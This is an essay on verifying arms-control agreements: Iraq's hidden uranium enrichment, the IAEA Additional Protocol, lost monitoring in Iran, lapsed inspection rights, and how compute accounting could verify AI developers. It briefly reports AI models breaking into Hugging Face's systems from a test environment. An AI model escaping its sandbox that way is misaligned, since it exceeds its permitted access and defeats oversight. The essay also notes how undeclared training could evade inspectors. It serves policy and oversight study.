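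The team found a better clue at Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The site had needed a huge supply of electricity, which did not fit that story. Experts who had worked on the American atomic bomb in the 1940s then studied photographs of the buildings. Information was also emerging that Iraq had used an old American method of enriching uranium with giant magnets. (Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need less than 5% and weapons about 90%.)

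Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. The second team traced the discs, which were the magnets, to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors learned where the magnets were and arrived there without warning. Guards refused them entry again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

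On 7 July Iraq admitted to its enrichment programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors in Baghdad seized documents about bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days to try to get the papers back. More careful counting at the declared buildings would have uncovered very little of this. The inspectors needed foreign intelligence, surprise visits and legal powers that Iraq had accepted only after its defeat.

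### Asking whether a declaration is complete

The IAEA began a reform programme, 93+2, to look for undeclared as well as declared activity. Part of the programme relied on powers the agency already had. A speaker in PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK* said the experience in Iraq showed that reforms had to cover undeclared work at places the agency already knew about.

Inspectors began to use environmental sampling, in which they wipe a surface with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up. This can reveal enriched uranium even after someone has cleaned the room. Baute calls environmental sampling one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. Governments also became more willing to share intelligence, and inspectors started to use press reports and commercial satellite images.

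Intelligence can mislead when nobody can check it on the ground. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In their absence, Baute writes, people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value, and defectors could tell stories that nobody could verify. By 7 March 2003, the returning inspectors had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their own search afterwards did not contradict the inspectors' findings. Inspections that allow for the possibility of deception can therefore also benefit a country that is telling the truth.

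The biggest reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a country can add to its ordinary safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol is meant to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". A country that adopts the protocol has to describe its nuclear industry from uranium mine to waste store. Inspectors can visit many more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already inspecting.

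Baute thinks such powers would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because inspectors could have asked to see the building next door. But Iraq could still have moved the work to a place like Tarmiya, which inspectors would have had to suspect before asking to visit.

In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) counted 140 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Another six had the protocol with a narrower agreement, according to IAEA figures for June 2025. Establishing that a declaration is complete takes much longer than signing the protocol. The IAEA had drawn its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, for only 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

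### What inspectors cannot see in Iran

Countries can refuse the Additional Protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) warns that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot credibly assure anyone that the country has no undeclared nuclear activity.

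The IAEA had already spent years investigating four undeclared sites in Iran. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* explains that the agency's May 2025 assessment found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. On 12 June, the agency's board ruled that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

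Inspectors planned to visit the enrichment plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Seventeen months afterwards, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

The agency has also lost track of uranium it used to check. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, according to the IAEA's director general. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors should verify such material every month but have not done so since the 2025 attacks. When the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and promised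 to explain them later (Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Satellite images have shown vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but not what they were carrying.

Inspectors returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites in 2025, according to the director general's November statement (IAEA, 2025). Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. In June, the director general signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). But in the quarter before the board's November meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

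Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again. The IAEA says Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. The agency had suspected Iran for years and kept asking for access, so complacency does not explain the failure of monitoring. Even a strong legal right to inspect works only if the country cooperates or someone can compel it to.

### Rights of access that lapsed or went unused

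Before 1991 the IAEA could already request a special inspection beyond declared sites if it lacked the information to judge whether a country was complying. According to Pursuit, the agency let this power go unused until officials considered it too politically sensitive to use. When the IAEA did request a special inspection in North Korea, the government refused.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each member a stronger right, to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection. No member has ever made such a demand, although members have accused one another of serious violations. A demand is in effect a public accusation, and a fruitless search would embarrass the accuser. Each year without a demand probably makes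 the first one seem more drastic. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but that effect is hard to measure.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided this problem by making inspections routine. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At first, each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year without having to accuse the other of anything. Each could also keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

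Inspectors under the INF treaty could visit only sites on an agreed list, and their inspection rights ended in 2001, though the treaty's missile ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty collapsed in 2019. Continued inspections might not have settled the dispute, because Russia could have kept the missile away from the listed sites.

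New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

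These cases suggest that a right of access weakens when nobody uses it, because each request then looks like a hostile act. However, regular use does not guarantee that access will last. Americans and Russians had inspected each other's bases for nine years under New START when inspections were paused. Both sides had good reason to accept the pause, but it became permanent once relations broke down.

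### Declared and undeclared AI work

Most outside evaluators of AI are in a similar position to the IAEA's inspectors before 1991. They test the model a company gives them, and may never learn of another training run or of a model that only the company's staff use. An evaluator could truthfully report that a model had passed every test, just as the IAEA truthfully reported that it could account for Iraq's declared uranium.

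Some of the most serious known problems have arisen outside the products that companies submit for testing. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were missing from platforms for its contractors, so a check of the filters on its public products would not have revealed the gap. Unlike Iraq at Tuwaitha, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. But an inspector who sees only what a company submits will miss accidental gaps elsewhere as easily as deliberately hidden ones.

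The summaries of internal risks that companies send California under SB 53 cover some of this activity, but contain only what the companies choose to declare. An evaluator working inside a company can see more, but still needs a way to find out what the company has not mentioned.

Computing hardware may give inspectors of AI developers something physical to check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use enough electricity to be noticed. An inspector could compare the chips a company has with the work it says they did.

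If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, the total is 9 million chip-days. If it declares 3 million for training, 4 million for serving customers and 1 million for experiments, the inspector can ask about the remaining million. Broken or idle chips might account for it, but so might an undeclared training run. The mismatch would show the inspector where to look, as the electricity supply did at Tarmiya.

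If a company hid a training run by recording it as customer service, inspectors would need to check what the chips were computing. Researchers have proposed security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification. It cautions that researchers have not worked out how to combine such methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses without creating new ones, and have barely examined many of the practical questions.

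Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They concede that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but think that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. They write mainly about agreements between countries, but add that the same methods could help a government regulate companies at home. A government would have an easier task than the IAEA in one respect, because it could fine a company that turned inspectors away.

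AI models and chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, so a stocktake can show that some is missing. Copying a model leaves the original intact, and an inspector who counts the copies in one building can't tell whether there are others elsewhere. Chips are easier to count than models, but they have many more innocent uses than highly enriched uranium. They also carry no trace of past computations comparable to the enrichment level that a laboratory can measure in a speck of uranium.

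The amount of material needed for a bomb also changes slowly, whereas better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Further training can make an existing model more capable using a small fraction of the original computing power. A regulator that asked only about training runs above a certain size would miss more of the dangerous work each year unless it kept lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring in more companies and researchers doing harmless work.
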